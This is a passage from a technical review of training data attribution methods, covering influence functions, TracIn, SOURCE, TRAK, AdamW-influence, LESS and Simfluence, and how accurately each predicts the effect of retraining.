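The derivation requires θ̂ to be a minimum, H to be invertible, and the shift to be small enough for a first-order expansion. Koh and Liang assume that R is strictly convex, so there is only one minimum, and retraining without z must end at the new minimum whatever the starting point. The formula doesn't include the learning rate, the number of steps or the order of the data.

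In the worked example, training stopped at w = 0.75. The gradients of A, B and the query are all −0.25 there, the Hessian is 1 and N is 2, so A and B each score ½ × (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.03125. The real effect of skipping either step was three times as large. The formula can't be expected to be accurate here, because w = 0.75 isn't a minimum.

If training continues to w = 1, all the gradients vanish and both scores are zero. These scores are correct for retraining to convergence, because either example alone leads to the same model, but they aren't very informative. With a squared loss, the formula can't rank the training examples of any model that fits them exactly, because their gradients are all zero.

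### What the inverse Hessian does

Without H⁻¹, the formula would be TracInCP with a single checkpoint at the end of training, up to a constant factor. Koh and Liang show the effect of H⁻¹ with a logistic regression that separates 1s from 7s in MNIST. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the query's label therefore looks helpful and every image with the other label looks harmful. Including H⁻¹ shows that many images with the query's label are harmful. One is a 7 that differs so much from the query under the model that training on it lowers the predicted probability that the query is a 7.

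The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain each direction in parameter space. If few of them constrain a direction, removing one example can change the parameters a lot in that direction.

Inverting the Hessian of a network with millions of parameters is infeasible, so Koh and Liang approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the query's gradient with an iterative method that only multiplies the Hessian by vectors. They do this once per query, then compute one dot product for each training example.

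One of their case studies shows the method at its best. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the 24 young children in the data had returned, and they deleted 20 of the other 21. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four children left in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example. The cause was not obvious from the model's coefficients.

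### Adding up the unrolled effects

The static formula looks nothing like a sum over visits, but we can get it from one. Suppose that every step uses the whole training set, and that the Hessian and the gradient g of example z stay constant during the run. Then z contributes ηg/N to each step. In a direction with curvature λ, every later step multiplies that contribution by 1 − ηλ. Over T steps, the contributions add up to

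(η/N) [1 + (1 − ηλ) + … + (1 − ηλ)^(T−1)] g = (1/N) · (1 − (1 − ηλ)^T)/λ · g

by the formula for a geometric series. Plain tracing ignores the later steps, which makes every term in the brackets 1 and replaces the middle factor with ηT. If training goes on forever and ηλ lies between 0 and 2, the power vanishes and the factor becomes 1/λ, as in the static formula. The table compares the three factors for a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps. The last column adds a constant of 0.1 to the curvature.

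| Curvature λ | Unrolled | Plain tracing, ηT | Static, 1/λ | Damped static, 1/(λ + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 6.34 | 10 | 10 | 5.00 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 10 | 1000 | 9.90 |
| −0.01 | 10.5 | 10 | −100 | 11.1 |

In the steep direction (λ = 1), each step erases a tenth of the remaining effect of earlier visits, so only the last few dozen visits still matter. Tracing counts all 100 in full and overestimates the total tenfold, while the static formula is right. In the flat direction (λ = 0.001), tracing is almost exact. The static formula is a hundred times too large because it assumes that the model without z would reach its new minimum, which would take tens of thousands of steps at this learning rate. With slightly negative curvature, the static formula has the wrong sign.

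The boundary between steep and flat directions lies around 1/(ηT), which is 0.1 here. Longer training lowers this boundary, so more directions count as steep and the static formula becomes correct for more of them.

Flat directions are common in neural networks. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) note in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that most eigenvalues of the Hessian (the curvatures of the loss along the Hessian's principal directions) cluster near zero. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant μ to every curvature before inverting the Hessian. With μ = 1/(ηT), the static factor is close to the unrolled one in every row of the table.

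The tracing column describes only the error from ignoring later steps, because real gradients change during a run and TracIn uses the query's gradient at each visit. Hydra, an existing method, comes close to that column because it keeps the query's final gradient and treats every Hessian as zero.

### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, turn this calculation into a practical method. Constant gradients and curvature are implausible for a whole run, so their method, SOURCE, cuts the run into segments and assumes constancy only within each one. It estimates a segment's average gradient and Hessian from the checkpoints saved in it. Within a segment of K steps, the factor for a direction of curvature λ is

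(1 − exp(−ηKλ)) / λ

which is nearly the same as the geometric series above. Every later segment then multiplies the result by exp(−ηKλ) for its own values of η, K and λ. If we split the 100 steps into two halves, a contribution from the first half keeps 0.7% of its size at a curvature of 1 and 99.5% at a curvature of 0.001.

With only one segment, SOURCE is roughly a static influence function with a damping of 1/(ηK). This gives a reason for choosing a particular damping value, which users otherwise have to tune by hand.

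SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over different random orders of the data, so it doesn't require a record of when the run visited each example. It can estimate how much an example mattered in the first third of training, but not the effect of a single visit in a particular run. For the Hessian, Bae and colleagues use EK-FAC, a compact approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix that treats each layer separately. This rules out negative curvature, which would make the exponentials grow very large. With six checkpoints, the method takes about six times as much computation as a static influence function with the same approximation. Averaging the parameters within each segment reduces that multiple to the number of segments.

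They tested SOURCE on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. The largest was GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. For each task they drew 100 random halves of the training data, retrained 5 to 100 times on each, and computed the LDS from the average results. With a single training run, SOURCE scored higher than TracIn, TRAK and static influence functions on every task. When they averaged the scores from ten runs, it scored highest on every task except CIFAR-10.

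The differences were larger where the static assumptions clearly fail. In one test, networks trained for only three epochs on data with 30% corrupted labels. SOURCE did best, and static influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better than TracIn on fully trained models. In another test, networks trained on one dataset and then on a second, and the task was to attribute the final predictions to the first dataset. A static method can only pool the two datasets and treat the final parameters as optimal for both. SOURCE treats each stage as a segment, and its scores from a single run usually beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs.

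This is good evidence, though the main comparison may somewhat overstate SOURCE's advantage. The static influence functions used a damping of 10⁻⁸. On FashionMNIST, the network trained for about 1,900 steps at an effective learning rate of 0.3 (ten times the nominal rate, because of momentum). The paper's formula suggests a damping of around 0.002 for this run. Part of SOURCE's lead may therefore come from better damping, which needs no checkpoints. SOURCE did well with one segment but usually did better with three, so following the trajectory seems to help as well.

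### TRAK and the frozen kernel

Another way to satisfy the static assumptions is to replace the network with a model that meets them. Near some parameters θ*, the network is approximately linear:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + ∇f(x; θ*) · (θ − θ*)

With a convex loss and a little damping, this linear model has a single minimum and an invertible Hessian. For a squared loss, the static formula can then be rewritten with tangent kernels in place of the parameters:

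static influence of zᵢ on z′ = e(z′) · [k(x′)ᵀ (K + NμI)⁻¹]ᵢ · e(zᵢ)

Here K is the table of kernel values between all the training inputs, k(x′) is the list of kernel values between the query and those inputs, and the subscript i marks the entry for zᵢ. Like the effect of a single training step, this expression is an error times a kernel value times an error, but the kernel value now accounts for what the model already learns from the other training examples.

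For A and B, all the kernel values are 1. With almost no damping, the corrected value is ½ for each, so each score is (−0.25) × ½ × (−0.25) = 0.03125, as before. With ten copies, each corrected value would be a tenth.

One can freeze the kernel at the start of training, in which case the errors have to come from the linear model's own solution. For networks of ordinary width, the after-kernel is usually a better choice. Without damping, multiplying all the kernel values by 100 changes nothing, because K⁻¹ cancels the factor. The overall growth in the kernel values, which makes frozen-kernel tracing so inaccurate, therefore does not matter here, but changes in the values relative to one another still do.

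*TRAK* (2023) linearises the network at its final parameters. It computes each training example's output gradient, compresses it by random projection to a few thousand numbers φ(z), and stacks these vectors into a table Φ. The scores of all the training examples for a query are

φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

The products of compressed gradients approximate the after-kernel. ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian, and Q is a diagonal matrix with a weight for each training example.

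A single linearisation is not very accurate, at least on small networks. In Bae and colleagues' test on FashionMNIST, TRAK had an LDS of 0.08 with one model, compared with 0.20 for TracIn. With ten models, each trained on half the data, TRAK rose to 0.26 while TracIn only reached 0.21. Averaging over models evidently accounts for much of TRAK's accuracy. *TRAK* reports useful results on image classifiers, on the language models BERT and mT5, and on models that link images to text, but notes that the method depends on how suitable the linear approximation is. The expectation that it will keep working for larger models is based on experience with language tasks.

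### How well static scores predict retraining

Koh and Liang compared their scores with leave-one-out retraining. For logistic regression on MNIST, the predicted and actual changes in a query's loss matched closely for the 500 most influential examples. They then repeated the comparison on a small convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 steps and whose Hessian had negative eigenvalues. With a damping of 0.01, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

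This evidence is weaker than it looks because the network had only 2,616 parameters and the comparison covered just the 100 examples with the largest scores. Retraining also started from the trained parameters (a warm start) rather than the original random ones (a cold start) and ran for another 30,000 steps, so it did not measure the effect of leaving an example out of the whole run.

Later tests were much less favourable. Basu, Pope and Feizi argued in 2020 that influence functions are fragile in deep networks because their agreement with retraining depends heavily on the network's width and depth, the weight decay, the query and the method used to approximate the inverse Hessian. Karthikeyan and Søgaard also found low correlations in 2021.

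Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, report results for five networks trained on MNIST. They deleted single training examples at random, measured the change in test loss and compared it with the influence estimates. The table gives Pearson correlations, and its last column is for the question they think influence functions really answer.

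| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The first two columns are close to useless as predictions. But each correlation comes from only about 20 deletions, so we shouldn't read much into a value like −0.55. A randomly chosen example also has very little effect on a network, and the randomness of retraining can easily hide it. In the SOURCE experiments, all the methods were much worse at predicting the effect of removing one example than of removing many, even after averaging over repeated runs. Some of the disagreement with leave-one-out therefore comes from noise in the leave-one-out measurements.

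### A different question

The 2022 paper by Bae and colleagues divides the gap between influence estimates and cold-start retraining into five parts. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the trained parameters and retraining from scratch. The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts like a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. The non-convergence gap arises because a network whose training stopped before convergence would keep changing if training resumed, even with no examples removed. The remaining two parts are actual errors, one from the first-order expansion and one from the approximate inverse.

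For most of the networks Bae and colleagues tested, the last two were at least ten times smaller than the other three. Non-convergence contributed the most in a small language model that trained for only ten epochs to avoid overfitting. They conclude that influence functions accurately compute the answer to a different question.

They call the answer to that question the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained parameters θˢ, which need not be a minimum, and finds the θ that minimises

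(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θˢ)) − ε ℓ(θ, z) + (μ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where ε = 1/N for the removal of one example. The Bregman divergence D measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones. For a squared loss, it is half the squared difference. The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data as they are, the second pushes up the loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. In effect, the PBRF asks how the model would change if it had to forget z while otherwise staying as it is.

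For A at w = 0.75, without damping, this expression is ½(w − 0.75)² − ½ · ½(w − 1)², which is minimized at w = 0.5. The query's loss rises by 0.09375, which happens to equal the TSLOO score. The static estimate of 0.03125 is a third of that because A is half of the training set, far too large a share for a first-order expansion to be accurate. With 1,000 identical examples instead of two, the estimated change in w differs from the PBRF by only 0.1%.

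The PBRF gives developers of these methods a well-defined target for testing better approximations of the inverse Hessian, which they previously lacked. Bae and colleagues also argue that it can replace leave-one-out for many purposes, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples. That is reasonable when someone will look at the examples afterwards. But the PBRF doesn't help a developer who needs to know what a model would have been like without certain training data, because it is designed to keep the old predictions.

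### How long the predictions hold

Schioppa and colleagues prove that static influence functions don't require a convex loss. If the trained parameters are a stationary point (the gradient there is zero) and the Hessian is invertible, then a slightly reweighted loss has its own stationary point nearby, and the static formula gives the direction to it. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining would reach that point.

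Damping doesn't fully solve the problem of negative curvature either. In their ResNet, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation was on the order of 0.0001. A damping above 5 would make every eigenvalue positive but would swamp nearly all the Hessian's information about the flatter directions. They recommend keeping only the few eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value and holding the other directions fixed.

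The more serious problem is that the parameters of two runs on slightly different losses drift apart. Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between these parameters that grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. Such bounds are often far too pessimistic, so the researchers also measured the distance. They took intermediate checkpoints of BERT and a ResNet, gave 16 training examples extra weight, and continued training with the same batches in the same order. The distance did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

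They also tested how this affects the scores. From a fixed checkpoint, they reduced the weight of one training example at a time by a hundredth and tracked the loss on 16 test examples as training continued. For BERT, the influence scores after a few steps predicted the changes in loss well, but the correlation soon fell and then fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never high and also declined. TracIn scores had the same problem, so using gradients alone doesn't avoid it.

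Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence scores can predict only a limited number of further training steps and should not be compared with retraining from scratch. They suggest using the scores for small corrections instead. To fix a wrong prediction, they relabeled the 50 strongest proponents of that prediction with the query's correct label and trained on them for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this worked far better than doing the same with random examples that had the wrongly predicted label. For the ResNet, the success rate was only 2% higher than with random examples.

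This seems to conflict with SOURCE, which predicts the results of complete retraining fairly well. But the tests differ in two ways that probably matter. SOURCE predicts averages over many random runs, so the drift specific to each run partly cancels out. It also predicts the effect of removing half of the data, which is much larger than the effect of giving one example 1% less weight.

SOURCE would still miss any exponential drift that negative curvature causes, because it relies on the Gauss-Newton matrix.

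### Removing groups

The first-order score for a group is the sum of its members' scores. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that this can be a loose estimate, because removing a large group may move the parameters a long way. In the one-parameter model, if we remove a fraction q of many identical examples, the estimated change in w is −0.25q at w = 0.75, while the PBRF gives −0.25q/(1 − q). The estimate is 10% too small when q is a tenth and 50% too small when q is a half. This is because the formula uses the Hessian of the full training set, while the total loss on the remaining examples has less curvature.

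Basu and colleagues add a second-order term that accounts for interactions within the group. For linear models, this improved the correlation with actual retraining across groups of different sizes and types. In the 2022 paper on the PBRF, the error from the first-order expansion and the warm-start gap both rose sharply for a small network on MNIST as more examples were removed.

Static scores may look better for groups than for single examples when measured by LDS, because LDS ignores the scale of the estimates. If the estimated effect of every subset is half its true size, the LDS is still perfect. Someone who wants to know how much worse a model would be without a particular source of text needs the size of the effect, and would do better to retrain without that source at least once.

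### Static influence functions in 2025 and 2026

The damped Gauss-Newton version has largely replaced the original formula. Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that the original form performs poorly in practice, and then present the PBRF. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the damped version to weight the data for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. The paper stresses that replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix yields the exact influence for the PBRF, but the formula is exact only for the first-order change in the PBRF. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) works on the remaining numerical problem with an iterative method called ASTRA.

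Much of this work on language models builds on *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which cites four earlier papers that found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks and adopts the PBRF as its target. The paper uses EK-FAC and covers only the multilayer perceptron layers, not the attention layers.

There is little direct evidence that static scores predict the results of retraining at this scale, and it is mixed. SOURCE's test on GPT-2 used 500 fine-tuning runs, which is feasible for a model of 120 million parameters but not for pretraining a large one. Static scores helped Wang and colleagues filter the Pile, but the older methods that Ilyas and Engstrom compared with MAGIC failed on Gemma-2B. A developer can reasonably use static scores to find texts worth reading, but there is less reason to trust them to predict what a large model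 would do if trained without those texts.

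## How accurate the estimates are, and where the errors come from

Static influence functions predict the results of retraining well in some tests and badly in others, partly because the tests measure different things. Tests of tracing methods differ in the same way, so an accuracy figure means little unless we know what the researchers compared the scores with.

### What the tests measure

To test a method against TSLOO, researchers measure the true TSLOO values for a sample of training examples. They then compute Spearman's rank correlation between these values and the method's estimates, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The test measures how well a method ranks visits by their effect on the outcome of one particular run, so it suits methods that unroll that run, such as SGD-influence, data value embedding and MAGIC. It doesn't suit SOURCE, which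 estimates an average over many data orders, or TracIn, which ignores how later steps change an example's effect.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions about whole training sets by comparing predicted and actual losses for models retrained on random subsets of the data. A method's prediction for a subset is usually the sum of the scores of the examples in it. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) uses 100 subsets. The LDS favours methods that estimate an average over runs, unless retraining repeats the original run's random choices, as it does in the tests of MAGIC.

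The LDS barely measures how well a method predicts the effect of removing every copy of a duplicated text. If the training set has ten copies of a text and the subsets are random halves, only about one subset in a thousand lacks all ten.

*Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test in which a method receives the list of batches in a new run and a query's loss before training, then predicts the query's loss after every step. The main measure is the mean squared error over all steps and queries. The test measures how well scores from past runs carry over to future ones, and it favours methods fitted to recorded loss curves. Unlike a rank correlation, mean squared error also penalises estimates that have the right order but the wrong size.

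Guu and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation, but they rank the queries by final loss instead of ranking the training examples. A method that predicted no change in loss could still score well if the queries with the highest initial loss also had the highest final loss.

### Three classes of error

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues treat TSLOO as the ground truth and sort the errors of unrolling methods into three classes.

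Config-level errors occur when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. A log of the run supplies the correct minibatches, their order and the learning rates. The optimiser is harder to match, because SGD-influence and data value embedding assume SGD, while most modern models are trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Algorithm-level errors come from approximations that save computation, above all the first-order expansion. System-level errors come from rounding and from graphics processors that don't give exactly the same result twice. System-level errors also affect the retrained models against which the estimates are checked, but Deng and colleagues found these errors to be small.

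### Accounting for AdamW

AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradients and one of its squared gradients. With gₜ for the minibatch gradient, the update is

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜλ)θₜ − ηₜ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + c)

The hats indicate that the averages are corrected for starting at zero. The weight decay λ pulls the parameters toward zero, and the tiny constant c prevents division by zero.

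This changes the effect of removing an example more than one might expect. Suppose the one-parameter model trains on A and B in one minibatch, starting at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and no weight decay. The average gradient is −1, so m̂ is −1, √v̂ is 1, and w moves to 0.5. Without A, the gradient is −0.5, but √v̂ also halves, so w still moves to 0.5. Under SGD, w would move only to 0.25 without A.

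The removal takes effect one step later. If the second step uses the same minibatch, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the original run reaches w = 0.97 and the run without A reaches 1.00. The original run moves less because its two gradients differ in size (−1 and −0.5), and AdamW takes smaller steps when the gradients vary. Removing A therefore slightly lowers the query's loss, even though SGD-influence scores A as helpful.

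To handle this, AdamW-influence removes the example from the gradient instead of from the parameters. At the chosen step s it replaces gₛ with gₛ − ε∇ℓ(θₛ, z), where ∇ℓ includes the factor 1/b. Setting ε to 0 gives the original run and setting it to 1 removes z. Differentiating the update equations at ε = 0 shows how the two averages start to change:

ṁₛ = −(1 − β₁) ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)

v̇ₛ = −2(1 − β₂) gₛ ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)

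The dots mark derivatives with respect to ε, and the product in the second line is entry by entry. The change in the parameters follows from the third update equation. At every later step, the shifted parameters change the minibatch gradient by Hₜθ̇ₜ, and this feeds into both averages. Deng and colleagues therefore stack θ̇, ṁ and v̇ into one vector Z that has three entries per parameter and obeys

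Zₜ₊₁ = AₜZₜ

The matrix Aₜ has the same role as I − ηₜHₜ in SGD, and reduces to it without the running averages, scaling and weight decay. At the end of the run, the parameter part of Z is the estimated gap, and the score is the dot product of this gap with the query's final gradient.

One backward pass scores all the training examples, as in data value embedding, and uses the same outer-product approximation of the Hessian. The larger state triples the memory and computation of that pass. Random projection no longer works, because it mixes the parameters and AdamW scales each one separately. Deng and colleagues instead keep a random subset of the parameters, and for language models they average the scores over ten such subsets.

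The table gives their Spearman correlations with TSLOO for models trained with AdamW. "SGD-influence" here means the fast version from data value embedding.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
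| | 10⁻⁴ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The new formula is better in every row, but the percentage gains the paper reports are a poor guide to how much it helps. A 500% gain for the convolutional network at a learning rate of 10⁻³ raises the correlation only from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still too low for the scores to be useful, while a 75% gain for GPT-2 at 10⁻⁵ raises it from mediocre to good.

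A reverse check gives convincing evidence that the formula needs to match the optimiser. When the MNIST networks were trained with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, SGD-influence reached 0.707 and 0.808, while AdamW-influence fell to 0.047 and 0.036.

By the paper's settings, all of these runs were very short: 78 steps for the MNIST networks, 48 for GPT-2 and 64 for Llama. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ no parameter in the MNIST networks can have moved by much more than 0.001. The highest correlations on MNIST therefore come from networks that had barely changed. For Llama, the learning rate was supposed to rise over the first 100 steps, so the run would have ended before the rate reached the value in the table.

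### Why the error grows with the learning rate and the remaining steps

Once the formula matches the optimiser, nearly all the remaining error in the multilayer perceptron comes from the estimated parameter gap. Multiplying that gap by the query's final gradient adds very little error, because removing one of 64 examples from a minibatch moves the parameters so little that a straight line approximates the query's loss well. In the one-parameter model, the estimated gap was exact, so all the error came from that multiplication.

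The estimate of the gap gains a small error at each step. The method assumes that the gradient changes in proportion to the gap, but the actual change also includes a term that depends on the gap squared. Each step adds this omitted term, multiplied by the learning rate, to the error, and later steps carry the error forward. Estimates for earlier visits to an example therefore accumulate more of these errors.

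The learning rate matters more than this suggests because it also sets the size of the initial gap. If the gap is proportional to η, the new error at each step is proportional to η × η², or η³. Relative to the gap, the error added at each remaining step is proportional to η². Halving the learning rate should therefore cut the relative error to about a quarter over the same number of steps, as long as the gap stays near its initial size.

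In the GPT-2 runs, the estimates lost more accuracy with longer training when the learning rate was higher. When Deng and colleagues doubled the number of training texts, and with it the number of steps, the correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵. In the MNIST runs, the ranking of examples within a minibatch became more accurate toward the end of training and was almost perfect over the last few steps, even at a learning rate of 10⁻³.

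However, these experiments lowered the learning rate without adding steps, so the models also learned less. Training a model equally well at a lower rate takes more steps, which cancels part of the gain in accuracy. By the estimate above, using twice as many steps at half the rate would halve the relative error instead of quartering it.

Deng and colleagues attribute the error in the gap to the first-order expansion, but their measurement doesn't isolate that source of error. The estimate also relies on the outer-product approximation and, for the convolutional network, on a random subset of the parameters. MAGIC differentiates the training run exactly, so applying it to the same networks would show how much of the error comes from the expansion alone.

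They also derive a way of estimating the error without retraining. For parameter i at step t, the new error is roughly proportional to

ηₜ ( ‖θ̇ₜ‖² / √v̂ₜ,ᵢ + [Hₜθ̇ₜ]ᵢ² / v̂ₜ,ᵢ )

The first term arises because the curvature changes as the parameters move, and the second arises from AdamW's division by √v̂. Adding up these amounts over the remaining steps gives an error proxy for each visit and requires one extra Hessian-vector product per step. The derivation drops constant factors, so the proxy can rank scores by reliability but can't measure the size of their errors.

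Deng and colleagues compared the proxy with the true error for all 4,992 training examples in the two MNIST networks, at two learning rates each. The Spearman correlations were between 0.83 and 0.89. The proxy is therefore useful for spotting unreliable scores, but the correlations are weaker support for the theory behind the proxy, because an example that moves the parameters a lot will tend to have a large error whatever the cause.

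### How far ahead to look when choosing data

The same trade-off arises when developers use influence scores to choose training data during a run. At each step, Deng and colleagues draw a random batch of candidates, estimate how much lower the validation loss would be K steps later if they trained on each one now, and train on the best. When K, the look-ahead horizon, is 0, the score measures the immediate effect, like a single term of TracIn but with AdamW's update in place of the gradient. When K spans all the remaining steps, the score is the full AdamW-influence.

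A longer horizon accounts for more of what later training does to an example's effect, but it also accumulates more error. For the multilayer perceptron on MNIST, with 32 of 64 candidates kept per step, the best horizon K was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. This is the expected direction, since smaller steps produce less error and so allow a longer horizon. But 25 was the largest value tried, so the best K at 10⁻⁴ may be higher. The best K also grew only fivefold while the learning rate fell a hundredfold, and the results come from a single small network.

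In four settings, choosing data during the run with a small or moderate K worked at least as well as computing full AdamW-influence on a finished run and retraining on the best examples. One setting was fine-tuning Llama 3.2-1B to answer questions in several languages, using half of the candidate examples from Tulu 3, an instruction dataset. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.886 with AdamW-influence during the run, 1.957 with the same method after a finished run, 2.029 with SGD-influence during the run, and 2.152 with TracIn after a finished run. The comparison didn't include random selection, so we can't tell whether TracIn helped at all.

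### LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted the gradient dot product to Adam earlier and more simply. Their aim was to choose data for instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow instructions. Starting from a few examples of a skill, such as answering questions in a given language, the method picks the 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples that should teach it best. The score adds up

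η̄ᵢ cos(∇ℓ(θᵢ, z′), Γ(z, θᵢ))

over the checkpoints i. Here Γ(z, θᵢ) is Adam's update direction for a step on z alone, η̄ᵢ is the average learning rate of that epoch, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Since Γ contains the running average of past gradients, most of it comes from examples other than z. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the current gradient supplies only a tenth of each new average. This probably changes rankings little, because the part carried over from earlier steps is the same for every candidate. AdamW-influence avoids the problem by differentiating with respect to z's share of the gradient.

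The cosine replaces the dot product because texts differ in length. The loss on an answer is an average over its tokens, and Xia and colleagues found that longer answers have smaller gradients, so a dot product strongly favours short ones. (*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) mistakenly states that the cosine stops long answers from dominating.) But the cosine discards the size of the gradient, so an example that the model already fits can score as high as one that it gets badly wrong, and the scores no longer estimate a fall in loss.

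Choosing data this way is also circular, because the checkpoints depend on the data the method is supposed to choose. Xia and colleagues get around this with a warm-up run of four epochs on a random 5% of the pool. They train only small added matrices (LoRA) and compress the resulting gradients to 8,192 numbers by random projection. If the target has several subtasks, they use each candidate's highest subtask score.

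Training on the selected 5% often gave better results than training on the whole pool, and examples selected using a small model also worked for larger ones. These results support LESS as a selection method, but they don't test attribution, because most of the candidates weren't used in the warm-up run. The selection rule may matter as much as the scores. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) separates the two by treating LESS as one similarity measure that different selection algorithms can use.

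Researchers also disagree about what the scores depend on. Xia and colleagues say that LESS finds examples with the right kind of reasoning, while other methods match superficial features such as topic. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* analyses the examples that LESS selects, and its title indicates the opposite view.

### Simulating the loss curve

Guu and colleagues don't use gradients at all. Their simulator, Simfluence, predicts the query's loss Lₜ after each step from the loss before it:

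Lₜ = αₜLₜ₋₁ + βₜ

Each training example i has two numbers, Aᵢ and Bᵢ. The sum of Aᵢ over the minibatch is αₜ, and the sum of Bᵢ is βₜ. A regression on recorded loss curves estimates Aᵢ and Bᵢ.

The factor αₜ lets an example's effect depend on how much loss is left. In the worked example, the steps on A and B each divide the query's loss by four. A simulator with parameters A = 0.25 and B = 0 for each example therefore predicts the run exactly and treats the two identical examples alike, whereas TracIn gives the first one four times as much credit.

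In their main experiment, Guu and colleagues fine-tuned a small part of T0, a language model with 3 billion parameters, in 32 runs, each on a different random selection of examples. They used 20 runs to fit the simulator, two to tune it and ten to test it. The tasks were COPA, where the model picks the more plausible continuation of a sentence, and RTE, where it classifies whether one text follows from another.

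| Method | COPA, squared error | COPA, rank correlation | RTE, squared error | RTE, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracInCP, 10 checkpoints | 5.87 | 0.45 | 3.32 | 0.04 |
| TracInCP, every step | 5.79 | 0.47 | 3.73 | 0.03 |
| Simfluence without αₜ | 2.51 | 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.54 |
| Simfluence | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

TracInCP did worse even though Guu and colleagues rescaled each of its predicted curves to fit the true losses as well as possible. They did this because the curves often had a reasonable shape but the wrong scale, since optimisers like Adam take steps of a different size from plain gradient descent. Using every step instead of ten checkpoints made little difference, so a lack of checkpoints wasn't the problem.

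The third row replaces products of gradients with actual changes in loss. Guu and colleagues equate this version with idealised TracIn and attribute its lead over TracInCP to TracInCP's gradient approximation. That explanation is plausible, but this version equals idealised TracIn (up to a constant) only when each step uses one example and the regression has no penalty on large coefficients, and these runs used minibatches of four. Simfluence also learns from 20 runs with a recorded loss curve for the query, which is more than a user who has trained a model once can provide.

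Simfluence can't handle new examples or queries because each training example has its own two numbers for each query. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*. Their simulator, GPTfluence, turns the example and the query into vectors with a fixed language encoder and computes the numbers from these vectors. It can also use the losses from several earlier steps and predict measures of text quality as well as loss. To fit and test it, they did more than 350 training runs on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

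| Average squared error over five tasks | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracInCP, every step | 0.41 | 0.84 | 2.34 |
| Simfluence | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| GPTfluence | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

GPTfluence was clearly the best. TracInCP beat Simfluence on the smallest of the three models and, on some text-generation tasks, on the largest model too.

The rank correlations in this comparison deserve little weight. With Pythia-410M on RTE, the dot product at a single checkpoint had 16 times the squared error of TracInCP, yet both had a rank correlation of 0.46. On translation, both reached 0.96. We would expect this if the ranking came mostly from the queries' initial losses, and a baseline that predicts no change in loss would have shown whether it did.

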